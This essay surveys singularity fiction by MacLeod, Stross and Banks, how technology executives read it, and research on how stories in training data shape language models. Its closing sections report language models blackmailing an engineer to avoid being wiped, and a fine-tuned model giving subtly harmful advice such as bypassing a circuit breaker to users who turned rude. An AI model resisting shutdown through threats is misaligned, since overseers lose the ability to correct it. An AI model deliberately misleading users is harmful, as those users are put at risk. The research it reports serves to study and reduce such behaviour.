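Mary-Lou Smith, who believes in the True Knowledge as firmly as Ellen does, gives the best reply in the novel. She asks why beings with more power and intelligence should be worse than humans, when it might be more reasonable to expect them to be better. Ellen, shocked, answers that good means good for us. Mary-Lou gently asks who "us" is. She says that humans and posthumans are all machines with minds in a mindless universe, and that "the possibility of working together" creates an "us", while only the impossibility of it creates a "them".

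Shalizi thinks that Ellen clearly loses this exchange unless she can destroy the fast folk, an exception that covers nearly everything she is arguing for. His example of two bandits helps explain why the exception matters so much. If they rob together, they take $1,000 each, and if they turn on each other, they get nothing. If only one turns traitor, he takes $2,000 and the victim loses $500. On a single raid, treachery pays whatever the partner does. But if the victim never cooperates again, the traitor gains $1,000 today and loses $1,000 from every later raid, so loyalty pays as long as there is at least an even chance, each time, of another raid.

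According to Shalizi, cooperation lasts where each side can hurt the other. If the fast folk could wipe out humanity in a single attack, or humans could do the same to the fast folk on Jupiter, no victims would be left to retaliate. Each side would then have a reason to strike first, even if neither were wicked. This is how Niven's protectors ended up at war for millions of years.

Ellen describes a way out in what she calls the second iteration of the True Knowledge. Babies can't hurt their parents but have great power over them, because parents value their babies and natural selection has made that nearly impossible to change. A superhuman mind that valued people this way would be safe to live beside, however strong it was. But the fast folk have no such attachment to humanity. One of Shalizi's readers, Matt, objected that humans could lose theirs too, once they can rewire their own brains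 and choose whom to care about, as Egan's Inoshiro did.

If the fast folk reasoned as Ellen does, they ought to exterminate humanity as soon as it became a threat, and she couldn't call them wrong. She cheerfully accepts this, and admits that humanity is evil "from any non-human point of view". Stapledon's John at least tried to show that his colony was worth more than the people it killed, but Ellen thinks such comparisons are meaningless.

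### "What are socialists for?"

Fantasy Literature's *The Cassini Division by Ken MacLeod* notes that MacLeod doesn't reveal the nature of the fast folk until the climax. It also warns readers not to assume Ellen speaks for him, because he makes fun of her even then.

Ellen was wrong to think the posthumans weren't conscious, so destroying them means killing people. But they are as dangerous as she said, and they threaten to overrun New Mars through the wormhole. The Division destroys them by bombarding Jupiter with comets. Reviewing the novel in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* in 1999, Shalizi had no idea whether its heroine was the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both, though the plot seems to support "both".

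This outcome supports Ellen's prediction about one set of minds, but it's much weaker support for her rule, because anyone who always strikes first at stronger strangers will never find out which of them were harmless. MacLeod also made the choice easier. Another of Shalizi's readers, Luke, pointed out that the fast folk were never especially trustworthy, and said he would have fought them even if he had been a follower of Kant. A harder test would have pitted Ellen against superhuman minds that had never harmed anyone.

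The ending complicates Ellen's philosophy. Reid, now a leading man on New Mars, says the Solar Union would have been better off leaving the fast folk to overrun his planet, and then asks, "what are socialists for?" In the discussion of MacLeod's *Response*, a reader argued that the scene fits the True Knowledge, because other people's welfare can be one of your own interests. That may be so, but the doctrine gives definite guidance only if people are as selfish as it claims. If "interests" covers anything a person happens to care about, including the fast folk, it no longer implies that Ellen should attack anyone.

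### A sky full of scrap

*The Sky Road* (1999) branches off from an earlier choice and follows a world without the singularity. The paper *Ken MacLeod* reports difficulty fitting the novel in after *The Cassini Division*, since neither book's history seems to include the other's events. In his introduction to *The Star Fraction*, MacLeod explains that the last two books are alternative futures of the same mid-century world.

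Half of the novel takes place in 2058 and after. Myra Godwin helps lead one of the few remaining nuclear powers, a tiny republic beside Kazakhstan. Reid's space movement is about to break away from Earth, and a communist army, the Sheenisov, is advancing from the east. Myra's last acts fill Earth's orbit with so much debris that nobody can fly through it. Without space travel, nobody can build a wormhole near Jupiter or become a god in its atmosphere.

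The other half is set centuries later in Scotland, where people remember Myra as the Deliverer. Clovis, a young scholar, works in a shipyard that is building a spaceship. He falls in love with Merrial, one of the Tinkers, who look after the surviving computers but no longer know how to invent new ones. She wants him to find out what the Deliverer really did.

Myra stops the singularity, which Vinge thought no law could do. She does it more or less by herself, by wrecking a place that everyone needs to pass through. But she only delays it, since the Scots will soon be back in space and somebody may try again. Her world also suffers heavily. A reader asked MacLeod why the Sheenisov, who win in the other future, lose in this one. He gave what he admitted was "a bit of a handwave", answering that they had to expand at just the right speed, and that the West fell apart before they were ready,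 so greens and barbarians took the cities instead.

The Solar Union's origins complicate the politics of the series. It grew up in the ruins made by the fast folk's viruses, so Ellen's utopia owes a good deal to the beings she hates, and in the future where they never exist, the socialists lose.

### The Rapture for nerds

Ellen calls what the Outwarders wanted "the Rapture for nerds", which has become the best-known phrase in MacLeod's work. In the Rapture, some evangelical Christians believe, God will lift the faithful bodily into heaven and leave everyone else behind to suffer. Ellen's joke is that clever atheists had found a way to believe the same thing. The SF Encyclopedia uses her phrase to sum up the idea of the singularity as transcendence without the mysticism.

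Most writers credit MacLeod with inventing the phrase. Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* says that he used it first, and calls it clearly dismissive and ironic. The novel it reviews uses the slightly different wording that has since caught on. But MacLeod has denied coining the phrase, according to his friend, the novelist Charles Stross. In an online conversation with readers, Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb (2012), *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, Stross reported that "Ken says he acquired" it elsewhere, but couldn't remember where. The evidence for the denial is therefore second-hand, and the coiner remains unknown because nobody in the conversation could name the earlier source.

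The comparison is much older than the wording. Stephens traces it to the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought that human intelligence was evolving towards an "Omega Point" resembling the mind of God. Stephens also finds a Marxist version, since classical Marxism sees history as heading for a final utopia. As an ex-Trotskyist, MacLeod was well placed to recognise the belief that salvation would soon come through history.

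The joke is a weak argument against the singularity, because people can hope for something in a religious spirit and still be right about the engineering. In the novel, the Outwarders do get their Rapture and are conscious to experience it. The phrase works better as a complaint about bad fiction. Canavan (2008) quotes Stross as saying that many writers had misunderstood Vinge and used the singularity as "magic pixie dust that could do anything". Stross described himself as a sceptic, not a hater, and said that it would be kind of cool if everyone uploaded to heaven tomorrow.

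The joke also draws attention to the people who stay behind. MacLeod changes the religious story so that the saved wreck the Earth as they leave, and the damned repair it and build a decent society.

### Banks's friend

MacLeod helped his close friend Iain Banks revise the Culture novel *Use of Weapons*. Banks had given up on an early draft, partly because its elaborate structure put the big revelation in the middle. MacLeod struck out purple prose, then suggested telling the main story forwards and the flashbacks in reverse, so that both would reach their climax at the end. Banks published it that way in 1990.

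Banks and MacLeod also shared much of their politics. The Culture and the Solar Union are both rich, stateless and socialist, contrary to Ludwig von Mises's argument that a socialist economy cannot plan rationally without market prices. In the Culture, Minds that can talk to everybody at once solve this problem. The people of the Solar Union rely on clockwork computers because they can't trust anything more intelligent.

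Banks and MacLeod disagreed most sharply about whether machine minds can be trusted. Ellen fears them much as Horza does in *Consider Phlebas*, but Banks shows Horza to be wrong and kills him, while MacLeod makes Ellen the heroine and lets her win.

If the Minds are kind because they take after the people who first made them, as Banks suggests, the fast folk should have been kind too. They began as Outwarders, who were human and brought whole human personalities with them, while no Mind was ever human. But they then changed themselves at enormous speed, with nobody to limit what they became. The Minds' designers kept some control over what new Minds would want, and the Minds went on living among people for thousands of years. Banks and MacLeod are therefore easier to reconcile than Horza and Ellen. Friendly minds might need both a good start and continued human company, and the fast folk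 lost that company almost at once.

Neither Banks nor MacLeod says how anyone could tell the two kinds apart in time to act. The Culture's founders must once have faced Ellen's choice, when their machines were just becoming too strong to stop and had no record of good behaviour. They waited, and it went well. Ellen refused to wait because she had already seen the computers fail on Earth.

### Economics 2.0

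Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) leaves out the war. Stross had the idea for it in the late 1990s, while writing credit card software for a company whose business was growing by 30 per cent a month, or about twenty-three-fold a year. According to *The American Interest*, the strain brought him close to a breakdown. On a weekend in Amsterdam he began to wonder what kind of person could live at the edge of a singularity, as the world changed monthly, then daily, then hourly.

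The novel follows one family over three generations. Manfred Macx, early in the century, gives his inventions away, and the people he has made rich support him out of gratitude. He keeps so much of his memory in his computerised glasses that when a mugger steals them he can hardly remember his name. His daughter, Amber, travels to another star as an upload, in a ship the size of a drinks can. The founders of the great civilisation she expects to meet have vanished, and intelligent corporations have taken over their network. These corporations seize her crew to use as a kind of currency, but the crew escapes with the help of one corporation that is really a scam.

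Amber comes home to find the solar system going the same way. Economics 2.0 has replaced the old economic system, and unmodified humans can't compete in it. Her son, Sirhan, explains that a person can add enough extensions to take part, but these replace the thread of conscious thought with a log of bids and requests. The result is very efficient, but "it isn't a conscious human being in any recognizable sense". Ellen made a similar claim about the fast folk and was wrong. The claim seems to be right in Stross's novel, but this gives nobody any advantage, because the unconscious traders do better business.

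The refugees call these new minds the Vile Offspring. The Offspring are dismantling the planets to build a Matrioshka brain, which is a set of nested shells of computing material around the sun, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. They don't seem to hate humans, but they have a more profitable use for the matter humans live on. Canavan places such stories in a long tradition of science fiction that pictures markets and planned economies as artificial minds, which would also include MacLeod's Black Plan.

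Ellen's enemy was in one place, within reach of her weapon, whereas Sirhan's people face an economy that their own grandparents helped to start. By the end of the century they live in habitats floating in Saturn's upper atmosphere. They are immortal and richer than anyone alive today, but they have to choose between becoming Vile Offspring themselves and moving further out.

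## AI companies and language models as readers of this fiction, 2002 to 2026

Several people who run technology companies have publicly said they love Banks's Culture novels. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects statements by Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Its summary also names Sam Altman of OpenAI, but the paper cites only commentators who compare OpenAI's plans to the Culture, so I would leave him off the list.

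Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015, and Bezos called the Culture series "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon was trying to adapt it for television. Neither man said much on those occasions about what he took from the books, but Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have said more.

### Two barges and a brain implant

Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002. Its rockets can land on robotic barges at sea, and in 2015 he named two barges *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*. *Elon Musk Names SpaceX Drone Ships in Honor of Sci-Fi Legend* traces both names to ships in *The Player of Games*. Boucher and McAvan call the barges rockets and trace the names to *Excession*, which seems to be a mistake, although Musk did register his family office as "Excession". The names show that he enjoyed Banks's jokes, but not whether SpaceX would have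 built anything differently without them.

In Banks's Culture novels, people communicate using a neural lace, a device that is put into the head when they are young and grows into and around the brain (The Business Standard, *Culture*). Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes brain implants. Sam Freedman says in The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025) that Banks's device directly inspired the company, and Constance Grady reported in Vox the same year that Musk originally called the implant a "neural lace".

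Banks supplied the name "neural lace", but the idea of linking brains to computers is much older. Vinge published a story about a chimpanzee wired to a computer in 1966, and his 1993 essay cites a 1962 Poul Anderson story about brain links. Musk could have found the idea in dozens of places. He also took the device without the custom that makes it tolerable in the Culture, where Minds could easily read people's thoughts but consider it disgraceful. A real company selling implants needs some rule of that kind, and it can't rely on its software to refrain as the Minds do.

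Musk has also claimed to share Banks's politics. In 2018 he described himself as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". In 2024 he told the VivaTech conference that AI would probably bring Banks's "space socialism", according to *The future of AI*, a post on the blog Language Log. By April 2025 he sounded much less cheerful. Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* quotes him as saying it increasingly appeared that "humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence".

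The Culture could not exist if humans were only a bootloader, a small program that starts a larger one and then has nothing left to do. Its people have lived beside the Minds for thousands of years, and Banks thought the arrangement was good for both. Literary Hub concedes that the machines get a lot of the best lines in the novels, so a reader could still come away thinking that they are what matters.

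### What Hassabis and Amodei took

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought. Boucher and McAvan cite a 2018 post in which he called the Culture series "brilliant", a 2020 podcast in which he offered it as a picture of how the universe might look once humanity had built AI and lived alongside it, and a 2023 interview with Ezra Klein. He has called the books formative and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can match people at most intellectual work.

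The future Hassabis is aiming for comes from Banks, but the ten Culture books don't explain how to reach it. Banks never told the story of how the Culture's founders got their first Minds right, which is the problem DeepMind is working on.

In May 2026 Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he thought AGI could arrive within four years, leaving society little time to prepare. His use of "singularity" comes directly or indirectly from Vinge, but by 2026 people used the word without having read Vinge, much as they say "robot" without having read Karel Čapek. "Foothills" suggests a long climb, whereas Vinge expected the change to be very fast.

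Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is the only one of the three who builds an argument on a particular novel. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) is about 14,000 words long and covers what AI could do for medicine, poverty, peace and work. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024) remarks that he admits only reluctantly to being a science fiction fan. But his essay ends with Gurgeh's victory over the Emperor of Azad in *The Player of Games*.

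Amodei concludes that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024) quotes him calling them "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". He thinks basic intuitions about fairness and cooperation tend to bring everyone onto the same side over time.

That may be true, but the novel is poor evidence for it, since Banks chose to make Gurgeh win. Niven started from different assumptions and wrote protectors who have been at war for millions of years. Gurgeh also has a far more powerful civilisation behind him. The Culture deceives him about why he is there, and one of its drones reflects the shot that kills the Emperor. If the Culture's values are a winning strategy in this book, that strategy includes secrecy and superior technology.

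The blog post *machina deus* makes a more personal criticism of Amodei. It finds a "deep longing for a submission to gods" beneath his essay's numbers and footnotes, and cites the closing paragraphs on the Culture as evidence. This seems unfair to me. Banks's Minds are godlike, but Amodei chose a story about a human player and drew a moral about human intuitions from it.

### Twenty researchers

Executives give interviews, so we know what they like to read. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard tried to find out about the people who do the research. For *What AI researchers read*, they interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading, and sorted the answers into six areas where literature plays a part:

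- what people choose to research
- why they entered the field
- how they form a community
- how they explain their work to the public
- how they think about ethics
- how they picture future societies that use the technology

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's interviews are much better evidence than a collection of quotations from famous people, because everyone was asked about the same subject. They show that reading can matter in these ways to some researchers, but not how often it does. Even if the twenty had been a random sample and half of them had named the same novel, the true share among British researchers could easily be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call the work a pilot study and offer the six areas as a starting point for further research. No larger survey seems to have followed.

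People are also unreliable about what influenced them. Someone who loved robot stories at twelve and became a programmer at eighteen will naturally connect the two, but plenty of other children loved the same stories and went into unrelated work. An interviewer who speaks only to AI researchers will not hear from them.

### "A dystopia for a road map"

The science fiction writer Charles Stross has been the best-known critic of how executives read the genre. In a November 2023 talk, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that rich men had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s, which are about powerful corporations and computer networks, and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He borrowed a joke about a company that proudly announces it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. In his *Scientific American* article *Tech Billionaires Need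 to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, he added that writers like him work to amuse an audience and earn a living, and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental".

The joke doesn't fit Banks very well. Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, points out that the Culture is a utopia, so nobody who wants to build it has mistaken a warning for a plan. Walter thinks Musk misses something else in the novels, and attributes this to his class as well as his money. Freedman disagrees with Stross even about cyberpunk. Freedman thinks today's technology leaders recognised its settings as dystopian and took them as prophecies of a world they needed to escape. Both critics are guessing what other people thought, and we can't tell from a list of favourite books which guess is right.

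Stross's modesty about foresight doesn't fit every author. Vinge and Banks were entertainers, but they also meant some of their ideas seriously. Vinge put dates on his forecast and defended it to an audience of engineers, and Banks worked out how many Orbitals you could make from one Earth.

Ideas also passed from technology enthusiasts into science fiction. Stross told AFP, in *Sci-fi writer Charles Stross’ dark take on Silicon Valley ‘religion’*, that one inspiration for *Accelerando* was the Extropians' email list, where people discussed self-improving AI, frozen bodies and space colonies, with "a strong libertarian bent". The same list argued over Vinge's singularity in 1998, and AFP says it also inspired the futurist Ray Kurzweil. So an executive who took his ideas from *Accelerando* would have been getting them partly from other enthusiasts, through a novelist who had found them very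 odd.

### The missing socialism

A second group of critics complains that Banks's rich admirers disregard his politics. Jacobin's *To Understand Elon Musk, You Have to Understand This ’60s Sci-Fi Novel* (2022) accuses Musk of idolising Banks and Kim Stanley Robinson while ignoring that both are socialists. Banks told an interviewer, "I pretty much despise American libertarianism".

Musk talks about socialism fairly often, and in 2018 he called himself a socialist, though one opposed to moving resources "from most productive to least productive". He seems to expect companies like his to produce the Culture's abundance. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* defends him and Bezos against a critic who thought Musk didn't understand Banks's books.

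Nobody in the Culture owns a Mind. A reader can like Banks's spaceships and reject his economics, but on this point the politics can't be separated from the machines. Every company mentioned here owns its AI systems and sells access to them or uses them to make money. An executive who wanted the Culture would need a plan to give up that ownership, or at least to share the income from it, and the admiring statements about Banks don't include one.

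Boucher and McAvan think the novels appeal to executives because of Special Circumstances, the secret service that does bad things for good ends. On their reading, it offers an excuse for lost jobs and weakened democracy now in return for a benevolent future. They don't quote any executive who cites Special Circumstances in this way, which weakens the charge. They rely instead on the name of Musk's family office, Excession. They take it to mean that Musk sees himself as a superior intellect manipulating everyone else, but a company's name is weak evidence for that.

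They doubt that Silicon Valley is simply trying to turn fiction into fact, and suggest that the novels work as "ideological readymades", familiar pictures that help people justify what they were going to do anyway. This more cautious claim is better because it fits the documented cases, most of which are names, recommendations and closing paragraphs. If it is right, Banks matters more to how these companies describe the future than to what they build.

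There are also good reasons to read novels this way. Two of Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's six areas are ethical thinking and picturing future societies, and fiction let people do both long before there was anything to test. Williams worked out how an order to protect people could drive a machine to expand, and Vinge worked out how careful researchers could lose control of one. The steps that lead to a novel's ending can be worth checking, even though the ending itself proves little because the novelist can choose a convenient one, as Banks did for Gurgeh.

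### A test that read like a story

AI companies now write short fictions to test how their models behave. In the best known, a language model reads a company's email. The emails show that someone named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe. Earlier versions of Anthropic's model, Claude, did so up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*.

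Researchers at Anthropic later tried to work out why. A language model first learns to predict an enormous quantity of text, a stage called pretraining, and is then trained to act as a helpful assistant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the second stage had barely covered situations like the test. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the test gave the model a job and tools to do it with. With little relevant training to draw on, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. The researchers think it "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

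They have some evidence that the model was playing a part. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training belonged to one character and didn't fully carry over to others. But this doesn't show where the model learned the part. Anthropic publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which includes newspaper columns, film reviews and the work of safety researchers, who have spent years describing in detail how a machine might resist being switched off, as well as novels. The company wrote "We believe", but Slashdot's headline dropped that qualifier and said such portrayals "were responsible".

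### Taking out HAL

The best way to measure the text's effect is to train models with and without it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed about 9 per cent of the documents to filter out discussion of AI and portrayals of sinister thinking machines such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus newly written documents about AIs, which made up roughly 1 per cent of the total. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

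The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, for instance, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered the situations in one group of questions but not those in the other. The models picked the bad action this often:

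| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI clearly affects how models answer such questions. But the ordinary model picked the bad action 45 per cent of the time, close to the half expected by chance. That looks more like a model with no settled pattern for how an AI assistant behaves than one that has learned to be a villain, though an average like this could hide strong leanings in both directions. Adding stories of bad AIs to the training changed the rate by only six points in the situations the stories covered, and had no effect in the rest. After the later training that makes a model an assistant, the model trained on those stories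 even did better than the ordinary one, and the researchers aren't sure why.

Good examples had a much larger and lasting effect. After the later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs picked the bad action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding good examples also worked better than filtering. The researchers note that in many of these documents the AI considers doing the wrong thing and decides against it. Removing every story about a dangerous machine would also remove those in which the machine resists the temptation to do harm. So novelists probably don't need to stop writing about dangerous machines to keep models well behaved.

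The experiment doesn't show how much of this effect is due to fiction. The filter removed news and research about AI as well as fiction about AIs like HAL, and the added documents included papers, lectures and news articles alongside passages of science fiction. The researchers tested fiction separately in a smaller trial. They added kindly AIs to 5,219 out-of-copyright stories, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, travelled with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. They also tried 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets helped far less than the documents in the main experiment.

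The researchers suggest that most of the words in a story go to scenery, plot and other characters, or that a small model can't apply a story about a pleasant raft trip to a decision about its own shutdown. The main documents also had an unfair advantage because they described the same kinds of situation as the test. The models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. The models also only had to choose between two printed answers, which is very different from running a company's email.

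### Stories as medicine

Kutasov and colleagues got better results with fiction. They had a language model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Many of the stories described an ordinary difficult conversation with a user, and none were about blackmail. The narration explained what the AI was thinking as well as what it did. The researchers had some of the AIs set healthy boundaries or respond calmly to criticism, because they hoped that a character with good mental health would behave well in situations nobody had written about.

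Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, together with such stories, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Part of that drop was due to the documents. Adding about 12,000 stories to a set of documents cut the rates of blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, compared with the documents alone. The researchers don't know what made the stories work, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have done as well.

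The result is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that stories had made it worse. The team also trained the model without fiction, using conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This reduced misconduct across three tests, including one for blackmail, from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Since several different methods worked, the success of any one of them is little evidence of what caused the misconduct.

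It is less clear why stories helped here but did so little for Tice and colleagues. The models and tests were different. Anthropic's stories also focused on the AI and its reasons, while Huckleberry Finn's companion was a minor character. If that focus explains the difference, an ordinary novel should have little effect for its length. *Look to Windward* spends far more pages on concerts, scenery and a composer's bad temper than on why its Hub Mind acts as it does.

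### Bees, crows and spreadsheets

Stories that don't mention AI can also change a model. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers further trained GPT-4.1, a finished assistant from OpenAI, on 6,000 very short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

Afterwards the researchers had ordinary conversations with the model on other subjects. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did in 16 per cent of conversations when the user turned rude, compared with 0.9 per cent for a model trained only on the harmless stories. In one exchange about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the model gave careful advice until the user insulted it, then recommended bypassing the breaker.

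A second model, Kimi-K2.6, also picked up preferences that stories only implied. The researchers trained it on stories in which helpers give good advice about spreadsheets and never say they dislike the work, but their fingers hesitate over the keys and the air seems to thicken. Asked to choose between spreadsheet tasks and comforting someone in trouble, the model then chose the spreadsheets 16 per cent of the time. The figure was 66 per cent after training on stories in which the helpers' body language suggested pleasure, and 43 per cent after training on neutral stories.

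The characters' manner also had a large effect on which habits the model copied. In one experiment, half the stories had a polite, helpful character who talked about bees whenever someone said "don't", and the other half had a dismissive character who talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case bees were easier to learn. The trained model copied the helpful character's habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive character's about 10 per cent. When they instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. It had learned both habits and used the one that fit the kind of character it was playing.

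These stories are a few hundred words long, have almost no plot, and repeat the same habit thousands of times, while a novel is a tiny part of the text that a model learns from. None of the experiments tested the fiction of Niven, Vinge, Banks or MacLeod, so any conclusion about their books is a guess. But if the same rule holds for them, an openly hostile monster like Vinge's Blight should have rather little influence on a polite assistant, because the two have so little in common. Banks's *Sleeper Service* would be a greater concern, because it is courteous, patient and devoted to its guest, as an assistant might be, yet it brings her former lover aboard without asking her first.
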